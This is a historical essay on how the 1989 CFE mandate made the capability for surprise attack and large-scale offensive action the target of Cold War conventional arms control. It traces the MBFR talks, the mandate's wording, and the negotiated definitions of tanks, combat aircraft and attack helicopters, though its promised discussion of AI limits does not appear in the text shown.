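# The CFE Mandate: Eliminating the Capability for Surprise Attack, and What It Suggests for AI Limits

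## Before 1986: the fear of surprise attack in Europe and the talks that counted soldiers

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that two rival alliances could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. "Conventional" here means non-nuclear. The negotiators had an unusual mandate, agreed in January 1989, to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. That mandate grew out of the military geography of Cold War Europe and an earlier negotiation that spent fifteen years counting soldiers, which was the wrong quantity to focus on.

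### Two alliances and one border

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), founded in 1949, committed the United States and Canada to the defence of Western Europe. The Soviet Union and its East European allies formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. The most dangerous place where the two alliances met was divided Germany. *An Unfavorable Situation*, by the RAND analyst Thomson (1988), puts the length of West Germany's eastern frontier, from the Baltic to Austria, at some 650 to 750 km. The land along it is hilly in the south and flattens in the north into a plain that armies have crossed many times. According to *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, by the US Air Force officer Bowman (1985), the Rhine lay only 150 to 200 km behind the border, and about 30 percent of West Germans lived within 150 km of the border.

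West Germany was too shallow for NATO to give up ground to gain time, so NATO planned a "forward defence" close to the border, with eight national corps (formations of several divisions each) side by side and little behind them. Thomson counted the equivalent of 34 NATO divisions on the ground in peacetime, against 57 Warsaw Pact divisions in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, 26 of them Soviet. The gap in tanks was wider. Bowman reproduces US Defense Department figures for 1981 that give the Pact 42,500 tanks in Europe and NATO 13,000.

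The Soviet war plan was to attack, although Soviet leaders called their strategy defensive. The CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977), which drew on Soviet military writings and exercises, described a campaign of about two weeks to destroy NATO's forces and overrun West Germany, the Benelux countries and Denmark. The 58 divisions then in place would start it, and 28 more would follow from the western Soviet Union. Soviet planners had once meant to bring up those reinforcements before attacking, but by the 1970s they preferred not to wait, probably because a slow build-up would give NATO time to match it or strike first.

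### How an armoured offensive works

*U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier, 1988), a study for the US Congress, reports that many defence experts thought an attacker needed three or four times the defender's strength at the point of attack. The Pact's advantage along the whole front was far smaller, but it could reach that ratio by concentrating its forces in a few sectors. As a simplified example using Thomson's division counts, suppose NATO spread its 34 divisions evenly over eight corps sectors, with a little over four in each. If the Pact merely matched NATO in six sectors, it would use about 26 divisions and have about 31 left for the other two, where NATO would have eight or nine. The Pact's overall advantage of 1.7 to one would become roughly 3.7 to one in those two sectors. NATO could respond only by moving troops after it had worked out which two sectors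 were in danger.

The massed divisions then try to break through on several axes at once, with fresh formations behind them to keep up the pressure. NATO's best defense against this was a strong reserve, but its reserve was weak. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* (1986), a critique of Western negotiating policy from a conservative think tank, said NATO needed 30 divisions in the line and 15 behind it. It counted 26 divisions in all, plus nine separate brigades and regiments.

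In the exploitation phase, tank and mechanised spearheads drive through a gap in the line and deep into the rear, encircle the defenders who are still holding their sectors, and seize the places from which the defence is run and supplied. The Soviets formed special units for this called Operational Manoeuvre Groups, which were self-sustaining, tank-heavy raiding forces meant to get behind NATO's lines ahead of the main body. According to Bowman, part of their job was to disrupt NATO's reinforcement.

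The balance also depended on how quickly each side could bring in reinforcements. Soviet divisions in the western USSR had to travel 600 to 700 km, and American divisions about 6,000 km. The United States stored equipment in Europe for soldiers who would fly in, and aimed to have ten divisions there within ten days. Thomson thought that "probably optimistic". Mobilising late could put NATO at a severe disadvantage. In Lussier's least favourable case, NATO mobilised a week after the Pact and France stayed out. Two days after the Pact began to mobilise, its advantage across the theatre passed 3.7 to 1. In her most favourable case, NATO mobilised promptly, Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out of the war, and the Pact's advantage never exceeded 1.3 to 1.

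### Surprise attack and large-scale offensive action

This picture combines two dangers, surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. In a surprise attack, the attacker uses forces already in place and strikes before the defender can mobilise or reinforce. Large-scale offensive action is a sustained campaign to seize and hold territory, unlike a raid or a local counter-attack. The CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984) set out four ways the Pact could start a war from a peacetime posture, ranging from one that relied almost entirely on surprise to one that relied almost entirely on the size of the attacking force. In the table, a "front" is a Soviet-style field command of several armies with its own air force.

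| Opening attack | Divisions | Preparation: minimum, then more realistic | Time left to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From peacetime posture | A few | 24 to 48 hours | Perhaps none: analysts might still be arguing when it began |
| Two fronts | About 40 | 5–6 days; 7–10 days | 4 days or more |
| Three fronts | About 60 | 8–9 days; 10–12 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | 85 to 90 | 15 days; up to 3 weeks | At least 13 days |

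Divisions that attack straight from barracks may gain ground early, but they lack a working higher command or supply system. A large campaign needs both, and it also needs a mobilization so big that it is hard to hide. The 1977 CIA study estimated that the call-up would take well over a million reservists and tens of thousands of civilian trucks, because few East European divisions and few Soviet divisions in the western USSR were at wartime strength.

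So the two dangers need different remedies. Moving ready tank units away from the border removes the threat of a quick attack, but a long campaign would still be possible after a few weeks of visible preparation. Cutting total stocks weakens a long campaign, but a handful of fully equipped divisions near the border could still strike at short notice.

Western experts disagreed about the danger of a surprise attack. American intelligence analysts found no evidence of a Soviet plan for an unprovoked one, and in 1984 they saw little chance that the Pact would start a war from its peacetime posture. They expected it to want at least three fronts first. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1982 that the Soviets could not win quickly in Europe at all. *Mearsheimer's Folly*, a later paper on NATO's credibility, returns to his argument. But General Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme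 commander, said in 1979 that the Pact's forward posture would let it attack without the reinforcements whose movement had traditionally given NATO its warning.

These positions are closer than they look, because Haig was talking about capability and the CIA largely agreed with him about that. Its 1977 study had cut the expected preparation time from weeks to less than one week. In 1984, CIA analysts wrote that their warning system was good at judging what the Pact could do but less reliable on what it intended, which might become clear only when the war began. This is a strong argument for arms control that limits capabilities.

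### The nuclear shortcut

NATO had long relied on nuclear weapons to make up for its smaller conventional forces. In the 1950s it threatened massive nuclear retaliation for any invasion. As Soviet nuclear forces grew, that threat became harder to believe, and in 1967 the alliance adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack at its own level and escalate if that failed. The strategy depended on conventional forces strong enough to hold for a while. General Bernard Rogers, Haig's successor, told Congress in 1983 that NATO members had "mortgaged our defense to the nuclear response" and that he would have to escalate fairly quickly if attacked.

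The Soviets had the reverse problem, since a successful conventional offensive would probably bring on the nuclear strikes they most wanted to avoid. Richard Falkenrath's encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* traces the treaty's origins to the belief that conventional weakness had lowered the nuclear threshold. He writes that this belief was possibly exaggerated, but that it created great interest in conventional arms control, above all in front-line states such as West Germany.

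### Vienna, 1973 to 1989

The first attempt was the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) talks. Both sides entered them mainly for reasons other than making an offensive harder. Senator Mike Mansfield was pressing for large American troop withdrawals from Europe, and a negotiation gave the administration a reason to refuse. The Soviet Union wanted a European security conference that would confirm the borders of 1945. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to hold both the talks and the conference.

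The talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. They covered seven countries: West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in the West, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the East. They did not cover Soviet territory. They also excluded Hungary, at Soviet insistence, although Soviet divisions were based there.

In an internal 1973 paper, NATO stated the Western aim as rough parity in ground forces through a common ceiling on manpower. It proposed limiting each side to 700,000 ground troops, and to 900,000 ground and air troops combined. The Warsaw Pact wanted separate limits on each nation and cuts of equal size or percentage, which would have preserved its lead. Bluth, who worked from newly opened archives, finds that the Eastern side sought to keep its advantages while constraining West German military power.

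NATO's opening offer did address the threat of attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology*, the West asked the Soviets to remove a tank army, with 68,000 troops and 1,700 tanks, in exchange for the withdrawal of 29,000 American soldiers. Two such armies then stood in East Germany opposite weak parts of NATO's line. The Soviets were not interested. In 1975 NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads and some of their aircraft and missile launchers as well, without result. In 1978 it said that the men and tanks could come from any five Soviet divisions in the area. In December 1979 it dropped the tanks and asked for 30,000 Soviet troops against 13,000 Americans. By December 1985 it was asking for 11,500 Soviet troops, some of whom could be support troops such as clerks and drivers.

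Meanwhile the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had. The Pact handed over its figures in 1976. In the version that Bowman prints, it reported 987,300 ground and air troops in the area, while the West estimated 1,162,000. To reach 900,000, the Pact had to remove about 87,000 people by its own count and about 262,000 by NATO's. Around 80,000 of the difference were Polish troops whom the East did not class as active combat forces. A more worrying 50,000 were Soviet, the equivalent of more than four divisions. NATO first offered to postpone full agreement on the numbers and then, in 1985, stopped requiring it before a first reduction, in return for inspections. The talks still closed without a treaty on 2 February 1989.

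### Why soldiers were the wrong thing to count

Limiting manpower was attractive because one soldier is roughly comparable with another, while tanks and aircraft differ enormously, and because Mansfield wanted to bring soldiers home. The West also had its own reason to avoid limits on equipment, since its reinforcement plan relied on American weapons stored in Germany.

Troop numbers were a poor measure of the ability to attack, though. The Pact led NATO by about 1.5 to one in troops and by nearly three to one in weapons. On Bowman's figures, the Pact increased its weapons by 64 percent between 1965 and 1980 but its troops by only 15 percent, so a negotiator counting only troops would have missed most of the build-up. US Senators Sam Nunn and Dewey Bartlett had told the Senate in 1977 that the Pact's firepower, readiness and mobility worried them more than its manpower.

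Equal ceilings on troops could even have helped the attacker. A cut to 700,000 troops on each side would have taken the Pact from about 58 divisions in the area to about 44, with some 25 more a short train ride away in the Soviet Union. NATO would have had to hold the same 700 km of border with fewer troops, and the Americans it had withdrawn would have been across an ocean. The Pact could still have covered most of the front with light forces and concentrated the rest at two or three points.

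The proposed ceilings also did not cover reservists. Soviet and American troops were to go home, but Polish, Czechoslovak or German soldiers cut under the treaty would have passed into the reserves, from which a general mobilisation would recall them. The MBFR cuts would still have had some value, because an army that must recall more reservists takes longer to get ready and its preparations are easier to see. Bowman and the Heritage Foundation were both arguing against the talks, and Bowman gives this benefit little weight.

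Last, soldiers are hard to count from outside a country. A Soviet brigade was in Cuba for almost two years before the United States noticed it. When the Soviets began to rotate their troops in East Germany by air in the early 1970s, the exchange took days, and Western intelligence took longer to check it.

### What a better target required

A better target for limits would need to be something that an armoured offensive requires and that inspectors can find and count. Tanks meet both conditions more easily than infantrymen do. In 1986 the Heritage Foundation proposed limiting the forward Soviet tank armies, bridging engineers, airborne troops, attack helicopters and ground-attack aircraft, either by restricting whole types of unit or by capping the weapons. It also wanted the area widened to all of Europe, so that a division sent home would still count. The 1984 table shows why any such scheme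 also needed to limit where the weapons were stationed, since a single total for the whole continent would leave each side free to keep its readiest divisions at the border.

None of this settled which weapons are offensive. NATO also needed tanks to counter-attack and close gaps. Researchers spent years looking for force levels at which either alliance could defend itself and neither could threaten the other. Lippert (2025) observes in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that the Soviet doctrine of defending by attacking made this harder.

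Bargaining was also difficult, because equal limits on tanks would require the Pact to give up many times more than NATO, and NATO had little to offer in exchange. Bowman thought in 1985 that the Soviets would never give up such a lead. He advised the alliance to drop MBFR and focus on a separate conference, then under way in Stockholm, on confidence-building measures between the two sides.

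## 1986 to January 1989: the mandate makes attack capability the target

The Soviet position that Bowman thought immovable began to change within months. In December 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, met each of his arms control negotiators alone and told them he wanted "real reductions". One of them was Oleg Grinevsky, who later led the Soviet side in the CFE talks. In an interview in the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, he recalled suggesting that Moscow accept one or two on-site inspections of its forces a year. Marshal Akhromeyev, the senior Soviet officer, would "explode" at such ideas in weekend Politburo meetings, and Gorbachev would mediate until everyone agreed. The Soviets conceded on inspections, and the Stockholm conference on confidence-building measures reached agreement in 1986.

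### Who first wrote "surprise attack"

On 18 April 1986 Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss cuts in conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals, an area that included Soviet territory, which the MBFR talks had left out. NATO replied on 30 May. Its *Halifax Statement on Conventional Arms Control* (1986) set up a high-level task force and gave the aim as a verifiable and stable balance of forces at lower levels, without mentioning surprise attack.

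The Warsaw Pact did so twelve days later, at a meeting in Budapest. Its *Appel des Etats membres de l'Organisation du Pacte de Varsovie*, usually called the Budapest Appeal, proposed reductions designed to lessen the risk of surprise attack. Each alliance would first cut 100,000 to 150,000 troops within a year or two. By the early 1990s, both would have reduced their ground and tactical air forces by about 25 percent, or more than 500,000 people on each side. Whole units would disband together with their weapons. Inspectors from an international committee that included neutral countries would watch railway junctions, airfields and ports.

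Western governments were interested but wary. According to Hansard (1986), the British minister Baroness Young welcomed "Eastern recognition of longstanding Western concerns" but objected to the assumption that the two sides were already equal. Equal percentage cuts would have preserved the Pact's lead in tanks. If both sides had cut the tank totals that Bowman printed by 25 percent, the Pact would have kept 31,875, still more than three times NATO's 9,750.

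The Pact had also chosen its remedy for surprise attack carefully. It wanted an early, substantial cut in tactical aircraft, where NATO was strong, and thinner forces along the dividing line, but it did not single out tanks.

That December, NATO's *Brussels Declaration on Conventional Arms Control* (1986) called for a focus on eliminating "the capability for surprise attack or for the initiation of large scale offensive action". In this exchange, the East had been first to write of surprise attack, and NATO added the references to capability and to large-scale offensives. The two phrasings lead to different treaties because governments can lower the *risk* of a surprise attack by announcing exercises and admitting observers, without giving up any tanks, but they have to change their forces to remove the *capability*.

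The East moved towards this position over the next year and a half. The Warsaw Pact's leaders met in Berlin in May 1987, and the East German envoy to the United Nations circulated their communiqué (Ott, 1987, *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*). The leaders now accepted that the two sides' forces were unequal in some respects, and proposed that whichever side was ahead in a given element should cut back. They also wanted both sides to withdraw the "most dangerous offensive weapons" from the zone where the alliances met. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, the Pact went further and wrote of eliminating both sides' potential to launch a surprise attack.

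### What each side hoped to gain

Gorbachev's main reason was economic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control in Europe*, published in February 1988, put Soviet military spending at about 15 percent of national product, most of it on conventional forces, against 6 percent for the United States. Grinevsky gave the same explanation. He said the country needed time and resources, and could get them only by removing the West's biggest fear, the size of the Soviet army in Europe. He also said that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was the only member of the leadership who really supported the eventual treaty, and that the others could not imagine a Soviet Union without an overwhelming military advantage.

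The Federation of American Scientists also argued that a settlement would let Moscow tolerate reform in Poland or Hungary, because it would no longer have to treat every change there as a military threat. That was an outsider's inference, but Grinevsky later listed reduced Soviet dominance over Eastern Europe among the aims.

NATO wanted the Pact to give up its lead in armour while giving up little itself. Its March 1988 summit statement said that the Pact had a capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action and that the allies "neither have, nor aspire to, such a capability". NATO expected the East to eliminate tens of thousands of weapons. The heads of government thought the capability consisted of forward-deployed forces that could move fast and had heavy firepower. They called tanks and artillery among its most decisive components and manpower alone "an imprecise guide",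 implicitly criticising the MBFR talks, which had focused on troop numbers.

The West had its own budget problem. Most allies had failed to keep up the 3 percent annual growth in defence spending they had promised in 1977, and the number of young men available for service was falling, so NATO was unlikely to close the gap in conventional forces by building up its own. The INF Treaty removed all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which made the conventional balance matter more.

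Many Western strategists still feared that talks would leave NATO worse off. A RAND analyst cited by the Federation of American Scientists thought that the Pact could cut three to five times as much as NATO and lose almost none of its ability to attack, while NATO might drop below the minimum it needed to cover the front. Others feared that talks would remove NATO's remaining nuclear weapons but leave the Soviet armoured divisions in place.

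### Plans for removing the offensive forces

By 1988 the debate had moved from whether to limit offensive forces to how to limit them. That spring, the political scientist Jack Snyder weighed Soviet proposals and Western options in *Limiting Offensive Conventional Forces*, an article in the journal *International Security*. In September, American and Soviet specialists spent a week in Moscow reviewing two detailed plans. The record is in the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies' *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe*.

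Jonathan Dean, who had headed the American delegation to the MBFR talks, made the first proposal. He wanted to halve the number of weapons in six categories over ten years: tanks, artillery, armoured fighting vehicles, armed helicopters, combat aircraft (ground-attack planes and fighters) and short-range surface-to-surface missiles. His steps were as follows.

1. The two sides exchange data on every unit down to the battalion, with locations.
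2. They clear all six kinds of weapon from a strip on either side of the inner-German border. The strip is 50 km deep in the West and 100 km in the East, because NATO had less room to fall back.
3. In central Europe, including the western Soviet Union, both sides come down to 10 percent below the level of whichever has fewer weapons. They cut a further 10 percent every two years. The rest of the continent follows on a similar schedule.
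4. Cuts take out whole battalions or larger units. The equipment goes to destruction or guarded storage, or replaces older weapons in the reserves, and a ceiling on reserves stops them from swelling.
5. Each alliance faces 400 to 500 inspections a year in the first phase.

The third step determines how much each side gives up. The Federation of American Scientists counted about 18,000 Pact tanks and 12,700 NATO tanks on the central front. On those figures, the first cut would bring both sides to 11,430, so the Pact would lose 6,570 tanks and NATO 1,270. After ten years each would have 6,350, a cut of 65 percent for the Pact and 50 percent for NATO.

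Nikolai Kishilov presented the second plan, an unofficial one from the Institute for World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), a Soviet research institute. The seminar report also set out what NATO was likely to ask for, drawing on a draft from the West German defence ministry.

| | Dean | IMEMO | West German draft and likely NATO position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in central Europe | 10 percent below the weaker side, falling to 50 percent over ten years | 50 percent below the weaker side for tanks and artillery, in one phase | 5 percent below NATO's level, as a first phase |
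| Aircraft | Attack planes and fighters | Strike aircraft, some of them naval | Exempt, at least at first |
| Zone cleared near the border | 50 km west, 100 km east | 100 km on each side, for the more mobile weapons | None proposed |

By NATO's estimates, the West German draft would have cost the Pact 25,000 tanks and NATO 800.

Aircraft caused the most trouble. Soviet officials said NATO had 1,400 more strike aircraft than the Pact, and offered to give up 20,000 tanks if NATO gave up those planes. The Americans answered that NATO's lead disappeared once the count included Soviet interceptors, which are fighters built to shoot down other aircraft. Soviet analysts then disagreed among themselves about whether an interceptor is a defensive weapon, since it can escort bombers and crews can sometimes refit it to attack ground targets.

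The seminar discussion showed the limits of the cleared zone, which had looked like the most direct answer to surprise attack. One Soviet participant calculated that a strip reaching 150 km into the East would give defenders only 24 more hours of warning and require the Soviet army to leave almost all of East Germany. Another suggested "thinning out" the zone instead. Armoured divisions could stay, but they would lose several tank battalions and their stocks of ammunition, fuel, spare parts and bridging equipment. Such a division could still fight where it stood, but it would struggle to advance far.

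Dean's deeper cuts also faced the objection about covering the front, since NATO had the same border to hold whether it had 12,700 tanks or 6,350. His plan depended on the idea that losing these weapons weakens an attacker more than a defender, and nobody at the seminar had shown how much more. In closing, Alexei Arbatov, co-leader of the Soviet delegation, said the two sides still needed, among other things, a more precise and shared understanding of the difference between offence and defence.

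### Gorbachev's cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988, before the talks began, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. The Federation of American Scientists lists 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 aircraft among the reductions. The Soviets would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 of the tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, removing about half of the estimated 10,000 tanks in their forward force there.

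The choice of units mattered as much as the totals. *The Gorbachev Cuts*, a socialist magazine article from the World Socialist Movement, noted that six of the fifteen Soviet tank divisions stationed forward would go, as would the assault-crossing troops and their equipment. These troops got an army over defended rivers, and an offensive into West Germany would have met one river after another. They were few compared with the tank force. They are a good example of an attack-enabling component, a part of a force that an attack fails without and that defence needs much less. The Heritage Foundation had put bridging engineers on its list in 1986, and the seminar report predicted that NATO would ask for limits on bridging equipment.

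American intelligence took the cuts seriously. The CIA's *At Cold War's End* describes them as part of an effort to move resources from defence to the civilian economy before the next five-year plan. Of the 500,000 troops to be cut, 240,000 were to come from forces west of the Urals. *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawal*, an intelligence memorandum of October 1989, found that about half of the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe, with the withdrawal period roughly half over. It expected a significant loss of combat capability there, and also found that the Soviets were modernising and reorganising the forces that stayed.

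The announcement made the Soviet position more believable, but it was not binding. Gorbachev could reverse it, and no inspector had a right to check it. Its figure of 10,000 tanks was also well short of the 25,000 in the West German draft.

### The mandate, clause by clause

Representatives of the 23 members of the two alliances began meeting in Vienna on 17 February 1987 to agree on what a new negotiation should cover. They worked alongside the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of 35 states that dealt with human rights and trade as well as security. This slowed them down because the United States refused to open the arms talks until the CSCE had agreed on new human rights provisions. The United States also quarrelled with France over the mandate and its scope. The 23 states initialled the mandate on 10 January 1989, and the CSCE attached it to its Vienna Concluding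 Document. The CSCE's successor, the OSCE, publishes the full text.

**Objectives.** The *Mandate for Negotiation on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1989) has three:

- smaller conventional forces on both sides, in a secure and stable balance;
- an end to disparities "prejudicial to stability and security";
- the elimination, "as a matter of priority", of the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action.

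The wording of the mandate's third objective is almost exactly what NATO had proposed in March 1988, except that "high priority" became "priority". No other objective has that label, but the states also wrote that "each and every participant" would contribute to all three. NATO had described the attack capability as something only the Pact possessed, whereas the agreed text treated it as something that either side might have and both had to remove.

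**Methods.** The states listed reductions, limitations, redeployment, equal ceilings and related measures, "among others". Most of this list also came from NATO's statement. Equal ceilings gave the West the principle it needed, because both sides would aim for the same final number instead of making the same cut. Redeployment addressed the danger of surprise attack, and reductions addressed the danger of a long campaign. The measures could differ by region, but not in a way that let a state evade them. The states also agreed to proceed step by step, so that no participant became less secure at any stage.

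The limits would apply to the participants' entire land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands. In the Soviet Union, that meant everything west of the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. Soviet divisions withdrawn from Germany to Ukraine would still count toward the limits, but divisions moved beyond the Urals would not. The states excluded south-eastern Turkey, marking the boundary with a line drawn from town to town.

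The mandate excluded nuclear weapons, which "will not be a subject" of the talks, and the states also agreed not to address naval forces or chemical weapons. Excluding nuclear weapons suited NATO, which had said in March 1988 that it would accept nothing that eroded its nuclear deterrent. But the Budapest Appeal had called for cuts in nuclear weapons with ranges up to 1,000 km. Excluding naval forces protected another Western strength. Soviet officials complained in Moscow that they had already agreed to leave ships out once, in the Stockholm talks, and wanted some forum to discuss them.

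Many aircraft and artillery pieces of the time could deliver either nuclear or conventional munitions. Under the mandate, no state could keep a conventional weapon out of the talks because it had other capabilities, or single out such weapons as a separate category. A nuclear-capable fighter-bomber would count like any other fighter-bomber, whatever its owner planned to load on it. The first rule kept NATO from exempting much of its air force as nuclear systems, and the second kept the Pact from using conventional talks to strip NATO of its nuclear delivery systems.

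The 23 states committed themselves to an "effective and strict" verification regime with on-site inspections "as a matter of right", so a host state could not simply refuse. They also agreed to exchange information detailed enough to check compliance and to allow "a meaningful comparison of the capabilities of the forces involved". This was a large promise after the long MBFR dispute over troop numbers, but they left the amount of detail and the order of the exchange to the negotiation.

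### A capability with no test

The mandate contained no test for whether the capability for surprise attack had been eliminated. The states specified no ratio of forces, minimum warning time or distance from the border, and they appointed nobody to judge. They also named no weapons, saying only that the talks would first emphasise "those forces directly related" to the objectives.

People in both alliances had described the end point only loosely. NATO wanted a Europe in which attack was no longer "a feasible option". A Soviet official told the Americans in Moscow that forces should shrink until "little or no offensive capability" remained on either side. IMEMO's researchers ran computer models of a war to test stability, but modelled only its first two weeks. Those weeks matter most for a surprise attack, but modelling them reveals much less about a long campaign after mobilisation. Any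 formal test would have required choosing between such measures, and any of the 23 states could block a decision.

The vagueness probably helped NATO and the Warsaw Pact agree. NATO said it had no capability for large-scale attack, and the Pact said its doctrine was defensive. A numerical test would have shown at once which claim was wrong.

It also left a gap between the second objective and the third, because an attacker can concentrate its forces even when the totals are equal. Suppose each side kept 20,000 tanks, the ceiling NATO was then considering, and the defender spread its tanks evenly over eight sectors. If the attacker held six sectors with a third as many tanks as the defender had there, it would have 15,000 left for the other two, against 5,000, a three-to-one advantage despite the equal totals. Real defenders keep reserves and move them, so the outcome would also depend on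 how much warning they had and how fast they used it, and a ceiling on tanks determines neither.

Inspectors would not be able to close that gap. The mandate gave them the right to verify compliance with "the provisions of any agreement", and states could comply fully with a provision without achieving its objective.

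## 1989 to 1990: choosing and defining five kinds of offensive weapon

The mandate named no weapons, so the negotiators had to choose them. NATO's opening paper, issued on 6 March 1989, three days before the talks began in Vienna, proposed limits on tanks, artillery and armoured troop carriers. It left out aircraft, which can destroy a brigade or a railway yard but cannot occupy ground. According to the Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* (1989), NATO wanted to deal first with the ground equipment that can seize and hold territory.

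This choice also suited NATO, which proposed a ceiling of 20,000 tanks for each alliance. By NATO's own count, the Warsaw Pact had 51,500 tanks in Europe and NATO had 22,224, so the Pact would have to give up 31,500 and NATO 2,224. Because the military argument and NATO's interest led to the same list, it is hard to tell how much the military argument influenced the choice.

The Pact wanted to add strike aircraft, helicopters and troops. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that in late May the Pact offered a ceiling of one million troops in certain "zones of contact", along with ceilings for strike aircraft, tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles. Stephen Ledogar, who led the American delegation, called the offer "a substantive and positive development". By the summer the Pact had also accepted NATO's figures of 20,000 tanks and 28,000 armoured troop carriers for each side.

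Both alliances now agreed in principle that the talks should deal with the most offensive weapons, but they still disagreed about which weapons those were. At their summit on 29 and 30 May, NATO's leaders claimed "concentration on the most offensive equipment" as a Western idea, although the Pact had proposed withdrawing the "most dangerous offensive weapons" two years earlier.

At the same summit the US president, George H. W. Bush, dropped the ground-only list. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the Proposal to Reduce Conventional Forces in Europe* (1989) gives the details that NATO presented in Vienna on 13 July. Each alliance would keep no more than 5,700 combat aircraft and 1,900 combat helicopters, 15 percent below what NATO then had. The limits would cover all those based on land in the area. Bush also proposed a ceiling on American and Soviet troops stationed abroad and wanted an agreement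 within six to twelve months. The Heritage Foundation reported that Britain and France resented the change to the list because they had wanted to save aircraft for a later negotiation.

### Aircraft: what they can do or what they are for

Moscow had asked for limits on aircraft, but it proposed to count only strike aircraft, meaning those equipped to attack targets on the ground, and to exempt interceptors as defensive. The Pact suggested 1,500 strike aircraft for each side. In January 1989 it had published figures crediting NATO with 4,075 attack aircraft in Europe and itself with 2,783. By those figures, NATO would have lost about 2,600 aircraft and the Pact about 1,300, roughly the reverse of what NATO was asking for in tanks.

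The Soviet Union also had more specialised aircraft than NATO. Most NATO fighters, such as the F-16, could both bomb ground targets and fight other aircraft, so nearly all would have counted as strike aircraft. By NATO's count, the Soviet definition would have exempted about 7,000 Soviet aircraft, including combat-capable trainers and modern fighters like the MiG-31. The Pact's January figures listed only 1,829 interceptors that it considered incapable of attacking the ground. The two counts used different rules, but the gap suggests that most of the exempted aircraft were ordinary fighters and trainers.

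NATO replied that crews could refit an interceptor to attack ground targets, a point Soviet analysts had already argued over in Moscow. It also replied that any of the 7,000 could shoot down NATO aircraft, whatever Moscow called them. An interceptor helps an offensive even if it never drops a bomb, because tank columns on a road are very exposed to air attack and need protection from the defender's aircraft.

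The Soviet case also had some merit. A country that gives up interceptors is easier to bomb, and a treaty against surprise attack should leave air defenses intact. But an interceptor that guarded Moscow could also escort an invasion, and nobody could write a rule that exempted it only for defensive use.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, taken from an official history of the American inspection agency, describes this as a dispute over how to define a combat aircraft. NATO wanted to define it by capability, so that any aircraft able to fly and deliver munitions would count, while the Pact wanted to define it by mission. NATO feared that exemptions by mission would let governments legally keep combat-capable aircraft outside the treaty's limits, since a government can change an aircraft's mission with an order.

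The two sides also disagreed about how many aircraft to allow. The Pact had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO's air forces, and Soviet negotiators wanted limits that would preserve that lead. They argued that NATO could build more aircraft if it wanted equality. NATO wanted a common ceiling that would have required the Soviets to give up thousands of planes, which their High Command would not accept. By September 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker was saying publicly that the treaty might leave out aircraft.

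Baker and Shevardnadze broke the deadlock in New York. By early October they had agreed that no country could have more than 5,150 combat aircraft in the area, which reflected the minimum the Soviet High Command said it needed. On 15 October the negotiators in Vienna limited each alliance to 6,800.

NATO got the definition of combat aircraft it wanted but accepted a higher limit in return. In 1989 it had proposed limits of 5,700 aircraft per alliance and 3,420 for any one country. The final limit per alliance was 6,800. In the data that governments exchanged when they signed, NATO declared 5,939 combat aircraft and so had none to cut. The Pact declared 8,372 and had to cut 1,572, or 19 percent, compared with 40 percent of its tanks.

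The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines a combat aircraft as a fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets" with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or other weapons. Interceptors therefore count. Versions of these aircraft used for other jobs, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare, also count, so a state cannot exclude a squadron by fitting its aircraft with cameras. Basic training aircraft do not count, and states could also exclude a limited number of two-seat combat trainers, but only by disarming them completely.

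The ceiling on aircraft left out 500 land-based planes that the Soviets had transferred to naval units. The Soviets argued that the treaty did not apply to naval forces, and they wanted these planes as a counterweight to NATO's carrier aircraft, which the treaty did not limit. NATO replied that a fighter with naval markings could still take part in a land offensive, and asked what would prevent Moscow from transferring more.

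The negotiators could not settle the question of land-based naval aircraft in the treaty, so they wrote a separate declaration. The declaration, reprinted in the White House's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), limits each state to 400 permanently land-based naval combat aircraft in the area and each alliance to 430. Maritime patrol aircraft are exempt, and navies may not keep any land-based attack helicopters there. Under the treaty and the declaration together, the Soviet Union could have 5,550 land-based combat aircraft. The declaration is a political commitment and has less legal force than the treaty.

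### Helicopters and soldiers

Helicopters caused less trouble, mainly because neither side had to give any up. The treaty allowed each alliance 2,000 attack helicopters. At signature NATO declared 1,736 and the Pact 1,701, so the ceiling only limited future growth.

The definition of an attack helicopter is narrower than the one for aircraft. It covers only helicopters that can fire guided weapons and have an integrated system for aiming them. A helicopter with only guns and unguided rockets is a "combat support helicopter", which the treaty does not limit. A state can also take a multi-purpose attack helicopter out of the count by removing its ability to fire guided weapons, but it cannot do this with a helicopter designed mainly for guided weapons, such as most versions of the Soviet Mi-24.

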